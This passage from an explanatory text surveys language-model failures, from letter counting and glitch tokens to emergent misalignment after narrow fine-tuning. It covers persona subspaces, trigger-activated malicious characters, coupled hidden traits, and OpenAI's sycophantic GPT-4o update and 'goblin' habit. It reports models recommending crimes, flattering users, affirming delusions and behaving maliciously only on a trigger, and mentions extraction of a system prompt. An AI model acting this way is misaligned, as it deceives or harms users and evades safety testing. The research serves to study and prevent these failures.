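People often test chatbots by asking how many times a letter occurs in a word. This is harder for a language model than it looks because the model receives text as tokens rather than letters. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues give the example of "northeastern", which one tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". These tokens do not match the word's meaningful parts, and the network receives each one as an embedding that does not directly show its spelling.

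To count the letter r, the model has to know how often it occurs in each token $t_k$ and add up the results:

$$n_r(\text{northeastern}) = \sum_k n_r(t_k) = 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2$$

A language model can learn that the token "ort" contains one r only indirectly, for instance from training text that spells words out. When it counts the letters in a word, it can recall a token's spelling incorrectly or add up the counts wrong. If the model first writes the word out letter by letter, each letter usually becomes a separate token, and the model then only has to count them.

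Hidden letters therefore make mistakes more likely but not inevitable. In Tang and colleagues' tests, every model counted the characters correctly in at least 80% of the tokens in its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in at least 88%, without step-by-step reasoning. These models had learned the lengths of most tokens although they never saw the letters. Tang and colleagues infer that most counting errors involve particular tokens. However, their test covers single tokens, and a question about one letter in a longer word adds steps.

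In another experiment, removing the glitch tokens eliminated only some of the errors. The researchers replaced each token with its individual characters or bytes, which fixed about 48% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, 51% in Qwen3.8-27B and 54% in Gemma-4-31B. For the rest, the models still failed to repeat, spell or count the string. Some of these failures may occur because a row of single characters is itself an unusual input, and others may be counting mistakes.

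### An emoji that does not exist

In 2025, users noticed that chatbots would say that a seahorse emoji exists and then fail to produce one. The Unicode standard, which defines the set of emojis, has never included a seahorse. *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025), a blog post, reports the failure in GPT-5 and quotes the programmer Theia Vogel's two explanations for the false claim. Many people also remember such an emoji, so the training text may contain their mistake. Unicode also has many other sea animals, so a seahorse would be a reasonable guess.

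Neither explains why the model cannot correct itself before it answers. *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, another blog post, quotes Brian Huang's proposal that the network builds an internal vector combining the ideas of "seahorse" and "emoji" before it writes an emoji. The network's last step compares this vector with the output embedding of every token and selects the closest match. That works for a fish or a horse, but no token matches a seahorse emoji, so the output is another emoji with a similar embedding.

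This explanation fits how output embeddings work, but it is informal, and the evidence for it is much weaker than for glitch tokens, where researchers could compare models trained on different text. It would also explain only the wrong symbol, not the false statement that the emoji exists, which is an ordinary factual error.

### Missing understanding or local defects

Critics of language models often take such errors as signs that the models do not understand what they are writing about. A more favourable reading is that each error comes from a local defect that further training can remove. The way to decide between these readings is to check whether a repair also works on cases it did not specifically cover. The repairs to KataGo mostly failed this test, since new kinds of ring still beat it.

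Glitch tokens fit the second reading best. If a model lacked any concept of an icon library, adding a space between "fort" and "awesome" would not supply one. The defect lies largely in how the model represents particular tokens, and most of these strings work once the software splits them differently. Ordinary training does not remove such defects because they arise where training provides too few examples. They have reappeared in new vocabularies for more than three years and are still repaired one token at a time.

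The reversal curse gives more support to the first reading. The third group of GPT-3's training facts described 30 people in both orders, but this did not help the model reverse facts about other people. Training on both orders of a fact works, but if the model stores the two directions separately, it has learned a second fact rather than the symmetry between them. Ma and colleagues' result may be an exception, since they aimed to make a model learn a general rule from one-way data, but the model still failed half of their reversal questions.

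When Berglund and colleagues put "A is B" in the prompt, GPT-4 could easily infer "B is A", so the reversal curse does not show that models are incapable of the logic. They fail when they have to reverse facts absorbed during training, and developers can avoid the problem by supplying the relevant document with the question.

Letter counting falls between the two readings. Models that can give the length of more than four-fifths of their tokens have learned something about spelling without being taught it directly. Tokens hide a word's letters, but the models can often get around this by spelling the word out. Their success still varies from token to token, whereas a person who can count the letters in one word can count them in any word, even a made-up one. The seahorse emoji is poor evidence for either reading, because many people also falsely remember one.

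## Narrow training that changes unrelated behaviour, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code (programs with security holes), and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It spreads much further than the trouble caused by a glitch token, which occurs only in text that contains the token. It also differs from the bias transfer seen in the image experiments of 2017 to 2022, because the new training creates the fault rather than failing to remove an old one.

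Nadaf (2026) reports the original rates in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions the researchers had selected, and in 6% on a wider set of 48 they had fixed in advance. In the usual test, a second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100, separately for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excludes gibberish. Later studies changed the questions, the judge or the training data, so their rates are not comparable with each other.

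As a control, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on nearly identical insecure code framed as teaching material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, which suggests that the apparent purpose of the code mattered more than its content.

### Two explanations

One explanation, which Nadaf calls the inference account, is that the examples act as evidence about who wrote them. A model predicts text better if it infers what kind of person wrote it, since someone who is careless on one page is likely to be careless on the next. Fine-tuning on insecure code would then make the model write more like a malicious author, and this would affect every topic because the model uses the same representation of the author for all of them.

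A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the teaching frame would matter. Suppose that one author in 1,000 is malicious, that a malicious author hides a security hole in 90% of programs, and that an honest author leaves one in 1%. Each insecure program multiplies the odds of a malicious author by 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90. After $n$ insecure programs, the odds are

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 90^{\,n}$$

The probability that the author is malicious is about 8% after one insecure program and 89% after two. But if the programs were for a security course, an honest teacher would write insecure ones just as often as a malicious author, so the probability would stay at 0.1%. A network does not do this calculation explicitly, but training that improves its predictions could have a similar effect.

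The other explanation, the accumulation account, does not depend on an author. Salman and colleagues' linear classifier kept its old response to any feature that was missing from the new data. By the same reasoning, training on one input can change the response to others that share its features. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that helps it write insecure code may happen to alter its advice on marriage.

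The two accounts make different predictions. If the inference account is right, the structure that links the topics should exist before the fine-tuning, and blocking it should prevent the misalignment. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics should also make the misalignment worse, because someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be a bad character than someone who gives it on one.

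### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that represents each token at each layer as a list of 5,120 numbers. Nadaf had the model write an answer under a neutral prompt, then fed that answer back to it twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. The answer was the same both times, so any difference in its tokens' numbers came from the description of the speaker.

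Nadaf repeated this for many prompts and found the four directions that accounted for most of the difference. They span a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional space. This subspace represents a persona, a pattern of behaviour that a model shows across topics. Nadaf computed a separate subspace for each of four topics, including code and sports. Their average overlap was 0.513 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size. The part they shared was mostly distinct from a corresponding subspace for writing style.

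In the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice in one field while subtracting the persona subspace from its activity on every pass through the network, so the training could not use those directions. SentDebias similarly subtracted gender directions from RoBERTa, but before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning restored the bias.

In the reverse experiment, Nadaf added the persona subspace to the activity of the original model, which had received no bad training. As the strength of the addition increased, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. The table compares both experiments with the same operation on random directions.

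| Model | Persona directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice, nothing removed | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the directions removed throughout | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Original model with the directions added | 45.4% | 0% |

Because Nadaf had fixed the subspace in advance, these results are strong evidence that something already in the model before fine-tuning can carry broad misalignment. Removing the subspace worked less well once a model had learned the bad behaviour, eliminating only 36% of the misalignment. Editing the weights afterwards did not work. When Nadaf cleared the persona directions from certain weights, a small push brought the misalignment back as easily as before, and about 97% of the re-extracted persona lay inside the space that the edit was meant to have cleared.

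Removing the persona subspace also eliminated the behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The model's score for giving bad advice in the trained field fell from 0.902 to zero, so the experiment can't show that a developer could stop a behaviour from spreading while keeping the behaviour itself. Nadaf acknowledges that the removal may have destroyed the model's ability to represent any bad character. The random control had the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace but may have carried much less of the model's activity, so removing it may have been a milder intervention.

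### What the experiment leaves open

All these results come from one model, and the original teaching control failed on it. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. With the teaching frame, 4.5% to 8.0% were, though under the inference account the frame should have lowered the rate.

A finer measurement gave that account some support. Nadaf calculated the direction of the first training step and how far it would move the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. Insecure code would move the model further than the same code with the teaching frame in 69% of 75 groups of questions. But the difference was only about 7% of the movement the two had in common, and ordinary friendly chat would move the model further than insecure code. Most of the movement at the start of training therefore had nothing to do with bad intent, which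 fits the accumulation account better.

The prediction about spreading the data across topics also had a mixed result. With the total amount of bad data held constant, training on four topics raised the probability of misaligned answers more than Nadaf's baselines did. When the measure also included aligned answers, one of the two comparisons reversed. Of the graded answers, 26.9% were misaligned after training on four topics, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, a difference that could be due to chance. Training on a benign mixture of the same size gave 1.0%, so variety alone did not cause the misalignment.

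Other teams have had mixed results reproducing the effect. Nadaf cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that emergent misalignment largely failed to appear across open models. Drake and Eberstadt, whom Nadaf also cites, removed a persona direction during training at two other model sizes, and misalignment fell in both. But misalignment rose from 24% to 51% when they pushed the model away from that direction, which sounds like a stronger version of the same remedy.

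The effect is clearer in some larger models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models from OpenAI and Alibaba on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Training on insecure code lowered the alignment score of all four. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 out of 100 after training on insecure code, but was 93.6 after training on secure code.

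Costa and Vicente also had each model answer a questionnaire about moral judgements while playing 100 different characters. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time. This rose to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after insecure code, and each character's answers became less consistent between attempts. They conclude that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, as well as moving it towards a darker character. Secure code caused part of the same damage, so some of it is a general effect of fine-tuning.

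### False answers that harm nobody

Developers seldom fine-tune a model on deliberately harmful text, but harmless text can also cause emergent misalignment, as Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong*. They collected wrong answers to school mathematics problems, sorted them into five levels from slightly wrong to nonsensical, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. They found the same pattern with wrong answers about trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

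The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers when responding in their own words, but still assigned a higher probability to the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The researchers suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. To test the idea in a more realistic setting, they changed one recent news fact at a time, as a developer might when updating a model. One dataset came from a model told to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. Another described a world in which the fact was true, along with all its consequences.

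The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and a probe of the model's internal activity usually found less trace of the true fact after training on it. Both results fit the inference account, though the researchers do not put it that way. Someone who knowingly insists on a falsehood is lying, rather than just giving a consistent report of an unfamiliar world, and may be bad in other ways.

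Screening the data would not have warned the developer. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of either kind of false-fact data. The same classifier and a second filter flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A method that looks for personas in the training data detected the falsehoods, but it scored both datasets about equally, so its scores could not be used to predict which would do more damage.

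Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the role of character more directly in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned two open models on answers written in the voice of an evil character and compared them with models fine-tuned on incorrect advice. Under a strict definition of misalignment, which required an intent to harm people or the promotion of crime or clearly unethical acts, incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment and the evil character caused much more. Training on the evil character also left scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, so the misalignment was not a side effect of lost ability. The comparison does not fully separate character from content, since answers in an evil voice probably contain more openly malicious material.

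Su and colleagues also made the character conditional on a trigger, such as a rare word. They trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with the trigger and 500 good answers to the same prompts without it. The models behaved almost normally until the trigger appeared, so a test without it would not reveal the change, as with the yellow square in the BadNets experiments.

### Where the personas come from

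If fine-tuning draws on a persona that already exists, the model presumably acquired it from its pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find out what kind of text that was. They fine-tuned four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 16.7% and 35.0% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice in the same fields.

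To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break down a model's internal activity into a small number of active features from a list of more than 100,000. Many features respond to a recognisable theme, such as sarcasm or requests for medical help. For each feature $i$, the researchers compared its average activity $Z_i$ in the misaligned model with that in the model trained on good advice:

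$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{misaligned}} - Z_i^{\text{aligned}}$$

Features for manipulation, mockery and attempts to make a chatbot break its rules had become more active, while those for refusing requests and describing oneself as an assistant had become less active.

A feature can change along with behaviour without causing it, so the researchers strengthened 126 suspicious-looking features one at a time in the aligned models. About a fifth of them produced misalignment. The strongest effect came from a Gemma 3 27B feature that activates when users try to turn a chatbot "evil". Strengthening it produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning the same model. Features chosen at random from the same group had almost no effect. Strengthening a Llama feature linked to the assistant role reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% in a model trained on harmful medical advice.

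Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most. They found stories and fan pages about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces on many subjects. The developers of the four models have not published their training data, so the documents came from a public collection of similar material. Finding text that activates a feature is weaker evidence of the feature's origin than showing that such text created it.

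The researchers also fine-tuned models on the documents themselves. They removed web clutter, had a language model write a suitable question for each document, and trained on the resulting pairs. This did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in Gemma 3 27B, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write a new question and answer inspired by each document. After training on 1,000 of these pairs, Gemma 3 27B gave 10.4% misaligned answers and 9.6% incoherent ones.

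The documents' topics contributed to this result, because synthetic pairs based on random documents gave only 4.0%. But topic alone was evidently not enough. A blog post placed after a question does not read like an answer, and training on such posts seems to have taught the models to produce web text. The synthetic pairs had the form of real answers, but a language model had also worded them, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

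Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. That would explain why the human-written text failed, because a page about a villain describes someone else, while a cruel answer to a user's question has the assistant speak as the villain. Fine-tuning on answers that people wrote in the voice of the same characters would help test this. As far as the researchers know, every dataset that has caused emergent misalignment through ordinary fine-tuning came from a language model, so it is unclear how often human writing could cause it by accident.

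### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Neither explanation lets a developer calculate how much of a behaviour will spread from the topic of training to others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that would predict this. They wanted one rule to cover varied effects, and they mention that traits have even passed from one model to another through number sequences. Their own experiments covered two personas. One gave unsafe advice, such as telling a beginner skateboarder to start with big flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. The other was sycophantic and agreed with whatever the user believed.

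The rule uses the probit transform, which converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of the curve that lies below $z$. Half of it lies below 0 and about 84% below 1, so the transform $\Phi^{-1}$ turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of the behaviour on the trained topic and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate on another topic, the rule is

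$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

This is a straight line with intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$. Miller and colleagues found the same form for classifiers in 2021, when they showed that accuracy on the usual test predicted accuracy under distribution shift across many models and training choices. Mukherjee and colleagues replaced accuracy with the rate of a persona's behaviour.

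For illustration, suppose the intercept is −0.5 and the slope is 0.6. If a model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, its transformed rate is about 1, and the rule gives −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1. This converts back to $\Phi(0.1)$, so the predicted rate of unsafe answers on the other topic is about 54%. If the medical rate is 50%, the transformed rate is 0, the rule gives −0.5, and the predicted rate is 31%.

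The researchers fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with many learning rates and other settings. For each pair of topics, the points from all the models lay close to a single line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, and penalties on large weights barely changed the slope. So a developer who uses these settings to limit how far a behaviour spreads to other topics will usually weaken it on the trained topic too.

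A line can fit the points used to draw it and still predict new ones badly, so Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the new model's average, and negative for worse ones. The median score was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 7 of the 50 scores were negative. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, which had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions after training on extreme sports, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. A developer would need to check the line on each new model before relying on it.

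The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Of 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs, Mukherjee and colleagues' judge rated 25.4% unsafe, while Betley and colleagues' stricter method rated 4.3% misaligned. "Unsafe" covers both bad advice and signs of malice, and bad advice is much more common. The straight line appeared with both methods.

### Training only the later layers

The slope did depend on which layers were fine-tuned. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers in each run. For transfer from medical advice to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 such comparisons for unsafe advice.

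The benefit depends on how well the model has learned the behaviour. The table shows the rule for two slopes, both with an illustrative intercept of −0.5.

| Rate on the trained topic | Predicted elsewhere, slope 0.6 | Predicted elsewhere, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 14% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% | 45% |
| 98% | 77% | 60% |

A lower slope reduces the spread only above 50%, where the transformed rate is positive. In practice the intercept can change too, so the crossover may not be at 50%. But the calculation matches the researchers' finding that training the later layers helps once the model has learned the behaviour well.

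The method did not limit the spread of sycophancy, which was almost complete whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. They suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. The model could also be learning a shortcut, because their sample questions on law and medicine both begin with users who give their names and state a belief. A model could learn to agree with anything in that form, whatever the topic.

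Limiting the spread of bad behaviour may also limit the spread of useful skills. When the researchers trained a Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training only the later layers again gave lower slopes, this time for correct answers on other kinds of text. Why depth matters is still unknown. Adding an unsafe direction to the model's activity triggered unsafe behaviour most effectively in the middle layers, so how easily a behaviour can be switched on at a given layer does not explain how far training that layer spreads it.

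### Traits that a model learns as a pair

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how one kind of behaviour spreads across topics. A model can also learn a link between two unrelated behaviours. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the term "behavioural coupling" to mean that training a model towards one behaviour also brings out another. They created such couplings on purpose, using documents about fictitious characters.

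One character, Ducky, explains science in the playful manner of a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The researchers generated 1,000 documents about Ducky, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They trained a model to predict this text, as in pretraining, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck manner. The model began to encourage users to let their friendships lapse.

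Hahm and colleagues did this with three characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. After both stages of training, the second trait appeared every time, in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to bring it out. It never appeared after training on the documents alone, and fine-tuning on the first trait did not produce it in a model that had not been trained on the documents.

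The researchers also checked whether any further fine-tuning would have the same effect. They took the Qwen model trained on documents about Quanquer, an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, and fine-tuned it to show an interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence instead of quantum mechanics. The wish to conquer humanity then appeared in at most 10% of answers. By comparison, fine-tuning the Qwen model on the trait from the documents brought out the second trait in 49% to 93% of answers across the three characters.

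The wording of the documents may explain part of this selectivity. The instructions for generating texts about the third character, Acaciawl, who loves owls and acacia trees, included the rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. They also included the rule that ordinary AI assistants have no favourite animals or trees, which may have helped keep the traits hidden at first. Real text would rarely state such rules, so naturally formed links between traits may be weaker or less selective.

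Two traits can become linked even if no document mentions both. The researchers added 1,000 documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document, old or new, described both the rubber-duck manner and the whisky, yet after fine-tuning on the rubber-duck manner alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of the relevant answers. The table gives the results for all three characters in Qwen3.5-9B.

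| Character | Trait trained later | Coupled trait | Coupled trait after training on a similar trait instead | Trait linked only through a second character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 0% and 9% | 100% |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Aiming to conquer humanity | 0% and 10% | 71% |
| Ducky | Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 0% and 4% | 64% |

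Each rate comes from ten questions with ten answers each, so small differences mean little. The experiments used concentrated sets of documents, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether similar links form during normal pretraining, where the text is far larger and more varied.

An ordinary safety test would miss this kind of coupling because the model does not yet show the harmful trait. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge also hardly change. A company that later fine-tunes the model could inspect its own data and find only cheerful explanations of science. Even a search of the original training text might find no documents that combine the two traits, as the whisky experiment shows.

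Instructing the model to show the first trait can reveal the second without any fine-tuning. When the researchers told the Qwen models to behave as the documents had described, without mentioning the coupled trait, that trait appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model. Searching this way takes much less compute than a series of fine-tuning runs, but a tester still has to guess which harmless trait to ask for and which harmful one to look for.

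Once the researchers knew the harmful trait, they trained the model to be less likely to give answers that showed it, and then fine-tuned the model on the harmless trait as before. The model learned the harmless trait, and none of its test answers showed the harmful one.

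## Habits that spread through ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

Hahm and colleagues linked traits on purpose in experimental models, but OpenAI has twice given ChatGPT unwanted habits by accident. In April 2025, an update made the chatbot flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. From November 2025, successive models mentioned goblins more and more often, and OpenAI published an explanation in April 2026.

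### The update that flattered users

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff updated it by testing many small training changes separately, combining them into one model, and then evaluating that model for release. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

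The new model praised almost anything. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI says the model also encouraged impulsive actions and made users angrier.

One of the changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. With two signals, the total reward for an answer would be

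$$R = w_1\, r_{\text{main}} + w_2\, r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. In this made-up example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has all the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. If thumbs ratings get 30% of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery. A modest new signal can therefore reverse a preference without anyone changing the main signal.

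OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback probably added to the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, a test that would show how much that signal contributed.

The model's instructions may also have contributed to the flattery. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompt, the hidden instructions that OpenAI gives the model, before and after the rollback. He identified differences that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI changed both the instructions and the model while withdrawing the update, so the improvement afterwards does not show which had contributed more.

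### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release. Its automated tests covered areas including mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the intended ones.

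The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with those of other users. Training had just rewarded the model for earning such ratings, so the company could not tell from good ratings in the test that the model was earning them by flattery. Testing an image classifier on held-out photographs has the same weakness when the photographs share the training set's spurious correlations.

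Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had made the model's sycophancy clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The same post attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records a user's first reaction to praise, but the same user may find the praise worthless after a month of it.

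Restoring the old weights was a more complete repair than most attempted on Go programs or image classifiers, because it removed everything the update had taught the model, including any improvements. For later releases, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

### Training a model to sound warmer

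The thumbs signal rewarded what users liked, so the increase in flattery is unsurprising. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether changing only a model's style is safer, as a developer might expect. They used five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o.

The researchers took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 answers in a warmer style, adding things like empathy and informal language while keeping the meaning and the facts. They fine-tuned each model on the rewritten answers, then tested it on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

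The warmer models made more mistakes than the originals on all four subjects. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest for trivia, at 4.9.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as a mention of feeling down or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to the error rate in each case.

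| What the user added to the question | Increase in errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's wrong belief. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the effect of warmth training, so sadness seems to matter more than emotion in general.

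Fine-tuning on any data can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but correcting for length only reduced the average increase in errors to 6.99 points. These checks are strong evidence that the warm style, or something that came with it, caused the errors. GPT-4o may have softened some corrections while rewriting the answers, despite its instructions. The researchers compared 50 rewritten answers with the originals, which would catch frequent changes of meaning but could miss rare ones.

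A developer would not have noticed the problem from common benchmarks. The warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the link comes from human writing, in which people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other. A model trained to imitate the kindness would also pick up the avoidance, much as Hahm and colleagues' models picked up a second trait from the documents about Ducky. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues shows that a developer can make a model more sycophantic without rewarding users' approval. A system prompt telling three of the models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. The study used no reinforcement learning, so it does not show that a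 friendlier style caused the April 2025 episode.

The size of the effect in real products is uncertain. Commercial chatbots go through longer training, which may correct some of the errors, and users may seldom express both sadness and a wrong belief when they ask a factual question. But companion apps may train on far more emotional conversations than the ones in this study.

### Goblins in ordinary answers

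After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become too familiar. OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain this, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still uncommon, so OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

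ChatGPT mostly used goblins as metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes an answer that called ovens "filthy little goblins". By the time of GPT-5.4, in March 2026, some users were complaining of goblins in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

This time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the goblins were concentrated in answers to people who had chosen "Nerdy". That setting added a system prompt asking the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension through language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT's answers and contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy answer therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average answer of any other kind:

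$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

Two thirds of the goblin mentions occurred in answers with the Nerdy prompt. An internet trend would have spread them more evenly, but this concentration does not show that training was responsible. A prompt that asks for playful language could produce more goblins by itself, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. The remaining third of the mentions, which occurred without the Nerdy prompt, is also unexplained.

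### The reward for creature words

OpenAI next examined the reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing answers to the same task removes the influence of the topic, so this is better evidence than the word counts. However, OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were, and the 76.2% is a share of datasets, not of answers. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the word from that of the style around it. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, which may have raised its score. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would have tested this,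 as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays.

Mother Jones attributes the high scores for answers containing "goblin" to human evaluators, but OpenAI's explanation does not mention any, and the scores could have come from another model. Either way, training would have made the word more common. OpenAI wanted playfulness in general, but training reinforces whatever tends to accompany high scores. The model learned to use goblins as a substitute for wit, much as an image classifier can learn a shortcut.

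### How the habit spread beyond one personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers given under the Nerdy prompt. A simple model shows why this did not confine the habit to them. Let the log odds that ChatGPT uses "goblin" in an answer be

$$s = b + c\,n$$

where $n$ is 1 with the Nerdy prompt and 0 without it. The number $b$ stands for everything in the network that makes the word likely in any answer, and $c$ for the extra push from the prompt.

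When a Nerdy answer with a goblin earns a high reward, training raises $b + c$. Raising $b$, $c$ or both would earn the same reward, but gradient descent changes every weight that contributed to the answer, so both go up. An ordinary answer has the score $b$, so goblins become more likely there too. After that, $b$ would come back down only if training on ordinary answers discouraged the word. Similarly, the sheep-and-goat classifier kept responding to the yellow square because none of the new examples corrected it.

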